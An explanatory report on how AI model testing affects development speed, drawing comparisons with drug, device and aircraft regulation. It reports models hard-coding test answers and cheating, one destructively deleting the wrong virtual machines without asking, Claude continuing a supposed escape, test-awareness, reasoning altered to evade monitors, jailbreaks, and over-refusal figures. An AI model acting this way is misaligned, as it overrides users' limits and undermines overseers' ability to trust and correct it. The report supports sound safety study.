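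OpenAI's own tests led it to strengthen the safeguards on its cheaper models. Terra and Luna, the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, reached the "High" level for cyber capability, as the larger Sol did. They were the first smaller models in any OpenAI family to reach that level in any risk category. If OpenAI had tested and protected only Sol, an attacker blocked by Sol's safeguards might have switched to a cheaper model that could do much of the same work.

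A model's abilities can also change after launch. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview about a month after the launch. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version completed another simulated attack, one that no model had finished before. Both versions had the same name, so anyone relying on the launch results would have underestimated the newer one.

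### Inability and refusal

A model that gives no useful answer to a dangerous question may not know the answer or may be refusing to give it. OpenAI tests its models on 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions about practical biology and treats the experts' score, 80%, as a warning level. GPT-5.4 scored 65% if refusals counted as wrong answers and 83.8% if they counted as right ones. How OpenAI counted about 11 refusals therefore determined whether the model scored above or below the warning level. OpenAI reports both scores to avoid underestimating its models.

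A helpful-only model should give a clearer answer, but it can still be reluctant to help. Anthropic read the reasoning of its helpful-only version of Opus 4 on one biology test and found that in about 2% of transcripts the model planned to give less detail because the request seemed harmful. Anthropic could not have learned this from the final scores alone.

Measuring refusals also helps developers find models that refuse too much. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.4 refused about 30% of harmless requests involving advanced biology. The figure fell to 8% for GPT-5.5 and 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This came with a small loss of safety, as the share of safe responses to the most dangerous requests fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for Sol. The drop in unnecessary refusals helps biologists who use the model, and OpenAI needed a test that separates harmless requests from dangerous ones to track it.

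### Testing with and without safeguards

Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests without safeguards, and about the same with them. The tests without safeguards revealed a growth in hacking ability, which matters if someone steals the weights or defeats the safeguards. Anthropic also needed the tests with safeguards to see that the protections offset this growth in the product customers use.

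The comparison also shows how much safeguards reduce a model's usefulness. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 on tasks that don't trigger its filters, and about as well as the older Opus 4.8 on tasks that do. A developer can use that gap to decide whether a more precise filter is worth building.

Bowen and colleagues set out how developers should use the two kinds of result to decide whether to release a model. A model that lacks dangerous abilities and reliably refuses dangerous requests is probably safe even to release for download. If it lacks the abilities but does not refuse, it may still be fit for release, but the developer should improve the refusals before releasing a stronger model. If it has the abilities but reliably refuses, it is fit to run only on the company's own servers. If it has the abilities and its refusals are weak, it needs better safeguards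 before anyone deploys it.

They applied this to four models in a small demonstration. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they estimated ability from chemistry questions too mild to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
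|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and o1 knew about the same amount of chemistry, but only GPT-4o often complied with harmful requests. The paper used arbitrary thresholds for what counts as dangerous, so its results illustrate the method but don't establish how risky these models were.

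Tests without safeguards can cause harm. In the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude was running without its cyber safeguards, as is normal for tests of hacking ability. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate the incidents, initially for eight weeks.

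### Cheating on tasks

A model can pass a coding test without solving the problem. For example, if a task asks for a program that sorts any list but the test checks only three lists, the model can write a program that contains just those three lists already sorted, which is useless to a customer. Anthropic tests for this behaviour, known as hard-coding. Its Claude 4 system card, as quoted in the *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), a record of discussions among users of the programming language Lean, reports that Opus 4 hard-coded answers 67% less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two models were released about three months apart, so the improvement took no longer than an ordinary product cycle.

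Cheating also makes it harder to measure ability. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the rest, its score is 50% or 70%, depending on whether testers count the cheated tasks as solved. Neither score shows whether the model could have solved those 20 honestly. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating unusually often and judged its own time horizon estimate for the model unreliable, so it had to rely on other results and on OpenAI's reports of incidents.

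UK AISI found that Sol tried to cheat in 12% of cyber test samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. On one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at the institute.

OpenAI saw related behaviour in internal use. A user asked Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Sol couldn't find them and ran a destructive clean-up on three others without asking, which may have erased unsaved work. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to Sol's greater persistence. Serious cases were rare but more common than with GPT-5.5. OpenAI released the model anyway, advised users to supervise long tasks, and left further fixes to later models. Testing had found the fault early, but OpenAI could not fix it quickly, and less than three months later similar faults led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

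### Weak points in products and safeguards

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI launched in July 2025, operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI's testers found two previously unknown security flaws in it and at first thought attackers could not exploit them. They later combined the flaws with an attack on the model itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the agent's session and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company fixed both flaws within one business day.

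The repair was fast, but the search took patience, and a tester with only a few days might have concluded that the flaws were harmless and stopped. CAISI had early access to learn how the product worked but attacked it after release, so the finding did not delay the launch, but customers used a vulnerable product until the repair.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025, through the launches of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI fixed weaknesses while the institute kept attacking the safeguards. In response to more than a dozen detailed reports from the institute, OpenAI changed its products, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained some of its filters. By the end, anyone developing a new universal attack would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned them before they finished. OpenAI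 deliberately did not tie this work to any one launch, so the testing need not have delayed a launch by months.

Anthropic made a larger change after a government team defeated its filters. It redesigned the structure of its safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than only that attack. It hasn't published how long the redesign took. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, also describes security improvements at both companies, but its account relies on the companies' own posts, so it isn't independent confirmation.

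By 2026, each round of repairs seemed to leave more flaws for testers to find. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the specific attacks, but the institute expected to find similar ones. Four private organisations also tested the safeguards from 3 June, and OpenAI dealt with all their findings before general release on 9 July.

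OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip. The best attack it found worked on 10% of tasks in a hacking benchmark at first and on none after repairs. At an illustrative $1.50 an hour, the search would have cost over $1 million, far more than the $156,000 that repeated runs of capability benchmarks might cost. Thorough safeguard testing could therefore raise a leading developer's costs above the earlier estimate.

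### The flattering version of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, and that night they changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

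OpenAI suspects that several changes combined to cause the fault. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, so the signal probably made the model flatter users more and weakened another signal that had limited the flattery.

OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, although its researchers were studying related problems. The update did well on automated tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial. The missing test was therefore only part of the problem, because OpenAI also had no rule requiring it to act on testers' warnings.

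OpenAI lost about five days to the mistake, from the first release to the end of the rollback, along with the update's other improvements. A flattery test would not have avoided the repair, but staff could have started it up to five days earlier, and users would not have received the faulty model. In response, OpenAI began adding flattery tests to its release process and promised to treat faults in behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch.

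### Whether tests repay their cost

Suppose a test adds c days to the schedule and has a probability p of finding a fault that would otherwise appear later. If early discovery saves s days, the test saves time on average when

p × s > c

Catching the fault in this GPT-4o update before release would have saved about five days (s). If a flattery test had delayed each update by one day (c), it would have saved time overall only if it caught such a fault in more than one update in five. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model in about a year and had to withdraw this one, so the test would have come close to breaking even on time alone. If the test could run alongside other work, it would add no delay (c = 0), and any fault it caught early would save time.

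The same reasoning supports testing snapshots during training, because restoring a missing dataset is much easier then than after customers have built products on the finished model. But Anthropic's documents don't give a value for s, because nobody knows how long the repairs would have taken after release.

These cases can't show that testing as a whole saves time. Companies choose which findings to publish and rarely announce a test that finds nothing, so published accounts make tests seem more likely to find problems than they are. Some findings also create work that the company might otherwise have avoided. Fixing a jailbreak that no criminal would have discovered takes time and saves none, although a company can't know beforehand which jailbreaks those are. The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that some tests save more time than they take, especially quick ones that run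 during training and look for faults that would annoy customers anyway.

### Evaluation awareness

What developers learn from a behavioural test depends on whether the model behaves the same way outside it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction a of the tests, the measured rate is

(1 − a) × 10%

Testers measure a misbehaviour rate of 9% when a model recognises one tenth of its tests, and 5% when it recognises half. A developer comparing two such models would conclude that misbehaviour had nearly halved, even though the models differed only in how often they spotted tests.

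Testers can look for remarks about being tested, but these are an unreliable guide to whether a model has recognised a test. Anthropic found 5 possible cases among 414 test conversations with Opus 4, nearly all late in the conversation. In Apollo's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, 16% of samples included a remark that the model's alignment was being tested, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The fall could mean that Sol recognised fewer tests or that it remarked on them less often. Examining a model's internal activity, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, avoids relying on what the model writes.

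Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. In about 70% of samples from one of Apollo's tests, Sol was completely wrong about what the testers were measuring. A model may also mistake a real situation for a test and act carelessly because it thinks nothing is at stake. In Anthropic's July incidents, Claude had been told that real computer systems were part of a simulation.

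One remedy is to make tests from real use. OpenAI took past conversations, removed the last reply and had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one. In these replays, Sol rarely reasoned about how it would be graded, but it did so much more often in some artificial tests. The method also works for coding tasks, where another model imitates the user's files and tools. When OpenAI showed a model pairs of real and replayed records and asked it to pick the real one, it chose the replay 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

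Replays contain only situations that users have already met, so they can miss the new uses that a new model may attract. OpenAI checked its estimates of misbehaviour for GPT-5.5 against real use and found that they were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Developers can use estimates that accurate to notice a large change, but not to rule out a rare disaster.

### Wrong measures and late results

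A test can also mislead when the model isn't gaming it. OpenAI dropped one set of research questions after finding that some were impossible to answer under test conditions, so even a perfect model would have seemed flawed. Longer answers tend to score higher on its medical benchmark even when they are no more useful, so OpenAI now adjusts the scores for length. The GPT-5.6 models scored lower than GPT-5.5 on two of its biology tests, and OpenAI suspects the tests have become too easy to show a difference between the models. The trial of GPT-4o measured whether users liked the model, which was a poor guide to whether it was good for them.

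Some tests find a real problem too late for developers to fix it fully before release. Anthropic found that when Opus 4 was led to believe it had already escaped from the company's servers, it usually continued the escape. Staff added training against this very late, and the behaviour largely remained in the finished model. Anthropic accepted the risk because the model rarely started such attempts and the company trusted its own security. Apollo's tests of Opus 4 came early enough to be useful, but nobody had repeated them on the final version by the time of release, so Anthropic had to infer from its own similar tests that the model had improved.

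A safety fault found late in testing can still help developers improve the next model. Anthropic dealt with some faults in Mythos 5 and Fable 5 mostly by changing the standing instructions in its own app, and planned to correct the training of future models. This avoids a delay, but those instructions don't protect customers who use the models outside the app.

### The objection that safety tests speed up capabilities

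Some people in AI safety worry that testing speeds up development, the opposite of the usual complaint. A benchmark gives researchers a target, and rivals can see from a published score what is possible. Testers also have to draw out a model's full ability. UK AISI does this with better prompts, further training on particular tasks and software tools for the model to use. Developers can use the same techniques to build better products. The institute has released its testing software for anyone to use.

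An older study, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), shows how hard it can be to separate safety from capability. It combined many models' scores on standard benchmarks into one measure of general capability, then calculated how closely scores on safety benchmarks followed that measure. For popular tests of ethical knowledge and truthfulness, the correlation was around 0.8, where 1 would mean that the two ranked models identically. For tests of dangerous knowledge, it was strongly negative, because more capable models know more that could cause harm.

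A high correlation means that a developer can raise its "safety" score just by building a more capable model, and can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Researchers who work to raise that score may also be doing capability research without intending to. But the study compared the scores of existing models and did not measure whether running the tests sped up anyone's research.

The problem is clearer in OpenAI's newer tests. To check whether GPT-5.6 could speed up AI research, the company measured how well the models found faults in research experiments, wrote fast code for OpenAI's own hardware and shortened the training of a small language model. The best human solution to the last task cuts training time by about 72%. A company would pay to improve any of these skills, so the tests could serve as training targets as well as warnings. OpenAI reports the scores but does not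 report training models on these tasks.

Paul Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, when he wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* in 2023. He is now head of AI safety at CAISI, according to Transformer. He accepted that publishing what models can do might attract investment, but thought that it reduced risk overall. In his view, if people fail to notice what existing models can do, the unused potential accumulates and someone may later exploit it all at once. Governments and safety researchers also need the information to prepare. He preferred progress that came from using language models as agents, because they work through problems in words that people can read.

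Tests of GPT-5.6 give some support to the last point. UK AISI found that monitors caught unwanted actions much more reliably when they could read the model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions. This advantage may not last, because OpenAI found that Sol could alter its written reasoning on request in 1.3% of cases when the reasoning was fairly long. That rate is low, but it is up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5.

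Another reply is that developers would draw out these abilities anyway. Anthropic noted in 2025 that it and many of its customers were already investing heavily in most of the skills that its AI research tests measure. A safety test adds little to an effort that large. This reply is weaker for abilities that few customers pay for, such as planning covert sabotage, because safety testers may be the first to try seriously to draw them out. Developers can limit the risk that testing advances such abilities by keeping the questions and methods private, which also keeps the answers out of training data.

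Targets can speed up safety work too. OpenAI tests whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material can hijack a model. On its test for search and software tools, the defence success rate rose from 42% for GPT-5.1 to 91% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers need that protection before they can trust an agent with their email, so the improvement makes the product more useful as well as safer.

If the objection is right, it should reassure people who fear that testing slows development and worry people who want more time to make AI safe. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because developers would measure coding and research skills anyway to sell their models.

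## What testing did to innovation in other industries

Governments have tested frontier models for only about three years, so both sides of the dispute use evidence from industries with a longer record of testing. Economists have measured the effect of testing most carefully for drugs and medical devices, but people debating AI cite aircraft and cars just as often.

### Aircraft, drugs and driving tests

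Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to approve a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Outside testers would examine models above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of those risks.

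People also call such proposals an "FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration. The label fits the early draft of the June executive order that would have made vetting mandatory. In August, David Sacks warned instead of a "DMV for AI", after the state Departments of Motor Vehicles, which license American drivers. He predicted it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" and handicap the United States against China. Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than American ones. The restaurant example shows that a regulated industry can stay competitive, but not how fast it would have developed without the rules.

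These comparisons imply different delays. By Amodei's figure, a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and most of that time is spent on trials in patients. A driving test takes less than an hour, so nearly all of the wait is for an appointment. Both waits count towards T in the delay formula used earlier, but hiring more staff would shorten only the wait for a driving test. The FAA's speed depends largely on how much a new design differs from one it has already approved. The comparison with cars, which Amodei also mentions, implies hardly any delay, because American carmakers certify their own models against federal standards and need no approval before selling them.

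### The 1962 drug law

Before 1962, an American company had to show that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most six months to object. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. The FDA had kept it off the American market under the existing law, but Congress responded by requiring proof that new drugs work, removing the deadline and giving the agency control over trials in people.

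Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell from 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 a year in 1963–70. To estimate how many would have appeared without the law, Peltzman used a simple model:

new drugs in a year = k × (drugs companies want on the market − drugs already there)

In Peltzman's model, the number of new drugs companies want to introduce depends on how many prescriptions people buy and how much they spend on doctors. Fitted to data from 1948–62, the model estimated that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap between that number and the number they introduced each year. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, about 25 more than companies introduced, and Peltzman blamed the law for the whole difference. Even after counting the money patients saved by buying fewer useless drugs, he put their net cost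 at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on drug purchases. The paper leaves out the law's effects on safety.

This method's weakness is that its model includes only demand, so the effects of anything else that changed after 1962 are attributed to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list several other possible causes. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Thalidomide had made companies and doctors more cautious, and one economist argued that this would have cut the number of new drugs even if the whole FDA staff "had gone fishing". Better science had made safety testing more thorough and expensive, whatever the law required. The FDA's first defence, that only unimportant drugs had disappeared, fits the data less well, because new drugs' share of total sales fell too.

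Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a control to separate these causes. Britain had the same science and the same alarm over thalidomide, but didn't require proof that drugs work until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered per dollar of research, with 1966–70 set to 100.

| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
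| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

Drug research productivity fell sixfold in the United States by the late 1960s and threefold in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the American law, the law accounts for the remaining factor of about two. A fuller statistical analysis estimated that the law multiplied the cost of each new drug by 2.3. The British decline also steepened after Britain tightened its own law in 1971. The starting point for the comparison is uncertain because there are only two years of British data from before the American law. The comparison may also understate the law's effect, because British companies had to meet American rules to sell in the United States.

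The criticism therefore reduces the effect Peltzman found but does not eliminate it. Part of the burden was delay, as the FDA's average approval time rose from 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. American companies also began introducing more of their discoveries in Britain first, or only there. This partly supports Sacks's worry about foreign competition, although the companies that moved their launches were still American.

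### Reviewers and queues

Suppose an agency reviews one AI model at a time, each review takes 20 days, and developers submit a new model every 15 days. Each model then waits five days longer than the one before it, so the thirteenth waits 60 days before its review starts. A second team of reviewers would eliminate the queue without shortening any test.

In 1992, Congress passed a law to speed up drug reviews by charging companies fees and using the money to hire reviewers. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 drug applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 people added to the FDA's staff. The amount of money seemed to matter much more than whether it came from taxpayers or companies. The law also set target dates for decisions, so extra staff may not fully explain the faster reviews that followed.

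*Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated that earlier access to drugs under the law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. It also estimated that at most about 56,000 years were lost to drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons. On those figures, much of the earlier waiting had added little safety. But the law mainly sped up the FDA's review at the end of the process, and the trials before that review still took years.

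### The first product of a kind

The most capable AI model is often the first with some new ability, so the closest parallel may be a medical device that has no predecessor. Stern (2016), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, compared the first device of each kind with the next company's version, using American approvals from 1977 to 2007. Approval took 7.2 months (34%) longer for the first device, which implies about 28 months instead of 21. The delay cost at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. Small companies were less likely to go first, perhaps because they were less able to afford the delay.

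Stern found that technical novelty explained little of the difference in approval times. Implantable defibrillators, for example, still took longer under a new product code even though the FDA had known the technology for years, according to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*. Written standards mattered more. For nine kinds of device, later entrants got approval about 40% faster, or 6.1 months sooner, once the FDA had published its criteria, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. Some of that speedup may reflect experience, since an agency usually publishes criteria after it has learned what to look for.

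### What patients gain from longer trials

Published criteria can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for years. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) examined 27 devices that the FDA had prioritized because they addressed an unmet need. Even so, their main trials took a median of three years, and the longest took about seven.

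Whether such a delay is worthwhile depends on what people learn from the trial. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2019) studies coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, from 2004 to 2013. European regulators asked only whether a stent was safe, while the FDA also required proof that it worked, which usually meant a large trial. European doctors therefore got new stents ten months earlier and had 39 to choose from, compared with 11 in the United States.

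But those doctors knew less about what they were using. As results came in from a stent's American trial, European hospitals used that stent more, and more consistently. Stents outside such trials showed neither pattern. From this, Grennan and Town estimated that the best policy would require trials at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe's, which is about what the United States already required. Europe was also benefiting from American testing without paying for it. If the FDA had lowered its requirements to the European level, Europe's benefit from stents would have fallen by 6.4%.

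Doctors learned almost nothing from stents already in use, because nobody systematically recorded which stent led to which outcome. If doctors had learned as much from use as from trials, regulators could have allowed earlier sales, and patients could have gained still more. The study doesn't measure the effect of weaker safety tests, because both systems required proof of safety.

### When companies no longer needed approval

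American rules sort medical devices into three classes. Class III devices need full approval with clinical evidence. Class II devices usually need a lighter clearance, based on their similarity to a product already on sale, and makers of Class I devices mostly just register their factories. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examines what happened when the FDA moved a type of device to a lower class, compared with similar types that stayed in the same class.

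Moving medical devices from Class III to Class II raised patent filings and applications to the FDA by 140–315%, with the largest increases among small and inexperienced companies. Serious adverse events did not rise significantly. Moving devices from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on patents, but serious adverse events fell. Rogers suggests that companies took more care because they could no longer cite the FDA's clearance as a defense in court. The drop was greatest at large companies, which can't escape big damages by going bankrupt.

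This is good evidence that approval requirements can hold back a whole line of products, including products that companies never submit for approval. But it covers only established devices, and Rogers warns that relaxing the rules early, while people are still learning how a product fails, can raise the risk.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017 as a variant of an airliner it had certified 50 years earlier. The new plane had software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. Two of the planes crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient oversight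 by the FAA". Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had followed the rules.

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX from 13 March 2019 to 18 November 2020, according to FlightGlobal, so airlines could not fly it for 20 months. The crisis cost Boeing about $20 billion, according to Reuters' *U.S. lifts Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes*.

Later versions had much more trouble getting approved. Boeing had planned to deliver the larger MAX 10 from 2020, but the FAA approved it only on 20 October 2026, and deliveries are expected in 2027, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). The smaller MAX 7 spent more than eight years in review, and the delays helped Airbus take a larger share of the market, according to Khaleej Times' *US regulator certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026). Stricter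 rules passed after the crashes caused some of the delays, and a separate fault in the engines' anti-ice system also contributed. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) reports just over 2,000 hours of test flights. One plane flying eight hours a day would finish those in about 250 days, so flight testing alone can't explain a delay of six years.

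A single case can show that weak scrutiny can cause a longer delay than it avoids, but not how often this happens. People study the MAX because it crashed, and the FAA has approved many aircraft that never had such a problem. A longer review also might not have caught the fault. By the break-even rule given earlier, an extra month of scrutiny would save time on average only if it prevented a 20-month grounding in more than one approval out of 20. That calculation leaves out the 346 deaths, which are a stronger reason for scrutiny than Boeing's lost time.

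### How much of this applies to AI

Medical trials take years because patients' bodies respond slowly, and a company can't finish a three-year follow-up in one year by spending more. Most AI tests are computation, so a developer with enough chips can run thousands of attempts at once and have results within hours or days. AI testing therefore mostly avoids the largest source of delay for drugs and devices. The doubling of costs after 1962 is a poor forecast for AI, except perhaps for tests that depend on people, such as studies of whether amateurs can do dangerous biology with a model's help.

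The evidence on queues and missing standards applies much better to AI. CAISI has little money, and few companies have seen the criteria in the August framework. Carpenter and colleagues' result suggests that fees from developers could pay for faster reviews, though it doesn't show whether a tester that relied on those fees would stay independent. Publishing the criteria would cost the government very little.

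Stern's result is harder to apply to AI. If the percentage carries over, reviewing a model with a new dangerous ability would take 28 days instead of the 21 for a familiar one, still within the 30 days that the June order allows. If the seven months carry over, the review would take longer than OpenAI has recently taken to release several versions of a model. In either case, the leading developer would bear most of the delay, and followers would be delayed less unless they depend on the leader's products.

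A delay also matters more when a product has a short life. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* explains that patents run from the filing date, so a longer assessment leaves a company less time to sell a device without competition. An AI developer that loses one month of a four-month lead loses a quarter of it, while a seven-month delay takes up about 6% of an illustrative ten-year device life.

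An approved drug stays the same molecule, but developers keep changing their AI models, sometimes under the same name, as UK AISI found with Mythos Preview. Fully testing every small change would be slow, but exempting small changes risks repeating the mistake regulators made with the 737 MAX, where one new piece of software made a familiar plane dangerous. Officials can safely skip reviewing minor updates, as Sacks said they would, only if someone first checks that the updates are minor.

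The studies of drugs and devices also count products that reach the market, because a company can't use an unapproved drug to invent the next one. AI companies do use unreleased models to develop new ones, so requiring approval before sale would slow AI research less than it slowed drug research. A rule that covered internal use would slow research more, and would be closer to the FDA's control over early trials in people.

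Developers are better placed than stent makers to learn after release, because they can monitor how people use the models they host. This strengthens the case for shorter tests before release if the developer can withdraw a model that proves dangerous, as the FAA was able to ground the MAX three days after the second crash. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded or stolen, so in those cases the tests have to come first.

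Nobody yet knows what a good standard would contain. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, points out that nuclear regulators assess a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor's core, and that drug trials measure predefined effects on health. The risks from AI are broader and vaguer, and other industries took decades to develop mature methods. Karnofsky would rather have companies publish rough safety rules early and revise them often, as they do with their products. When he wrote, no AI system clearly posed the worst of these risks, so testers had little to study. The break-ins of 2026 have since given them real cases, at least for hacking.

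Provisional rules could give developers some of the predictability that helped device makers, but a rule that changes every few months is harder to plan around than the FDA's published criteria. Testers could also approve a model on a measure they later abandon, as OpenAI abandoned its flawed set of research questions. Regulators could limit both problems by fixing the length of the review and the appeals process, and revising only the tests. Neither the review length nor the appeals process needs to wait for better science.
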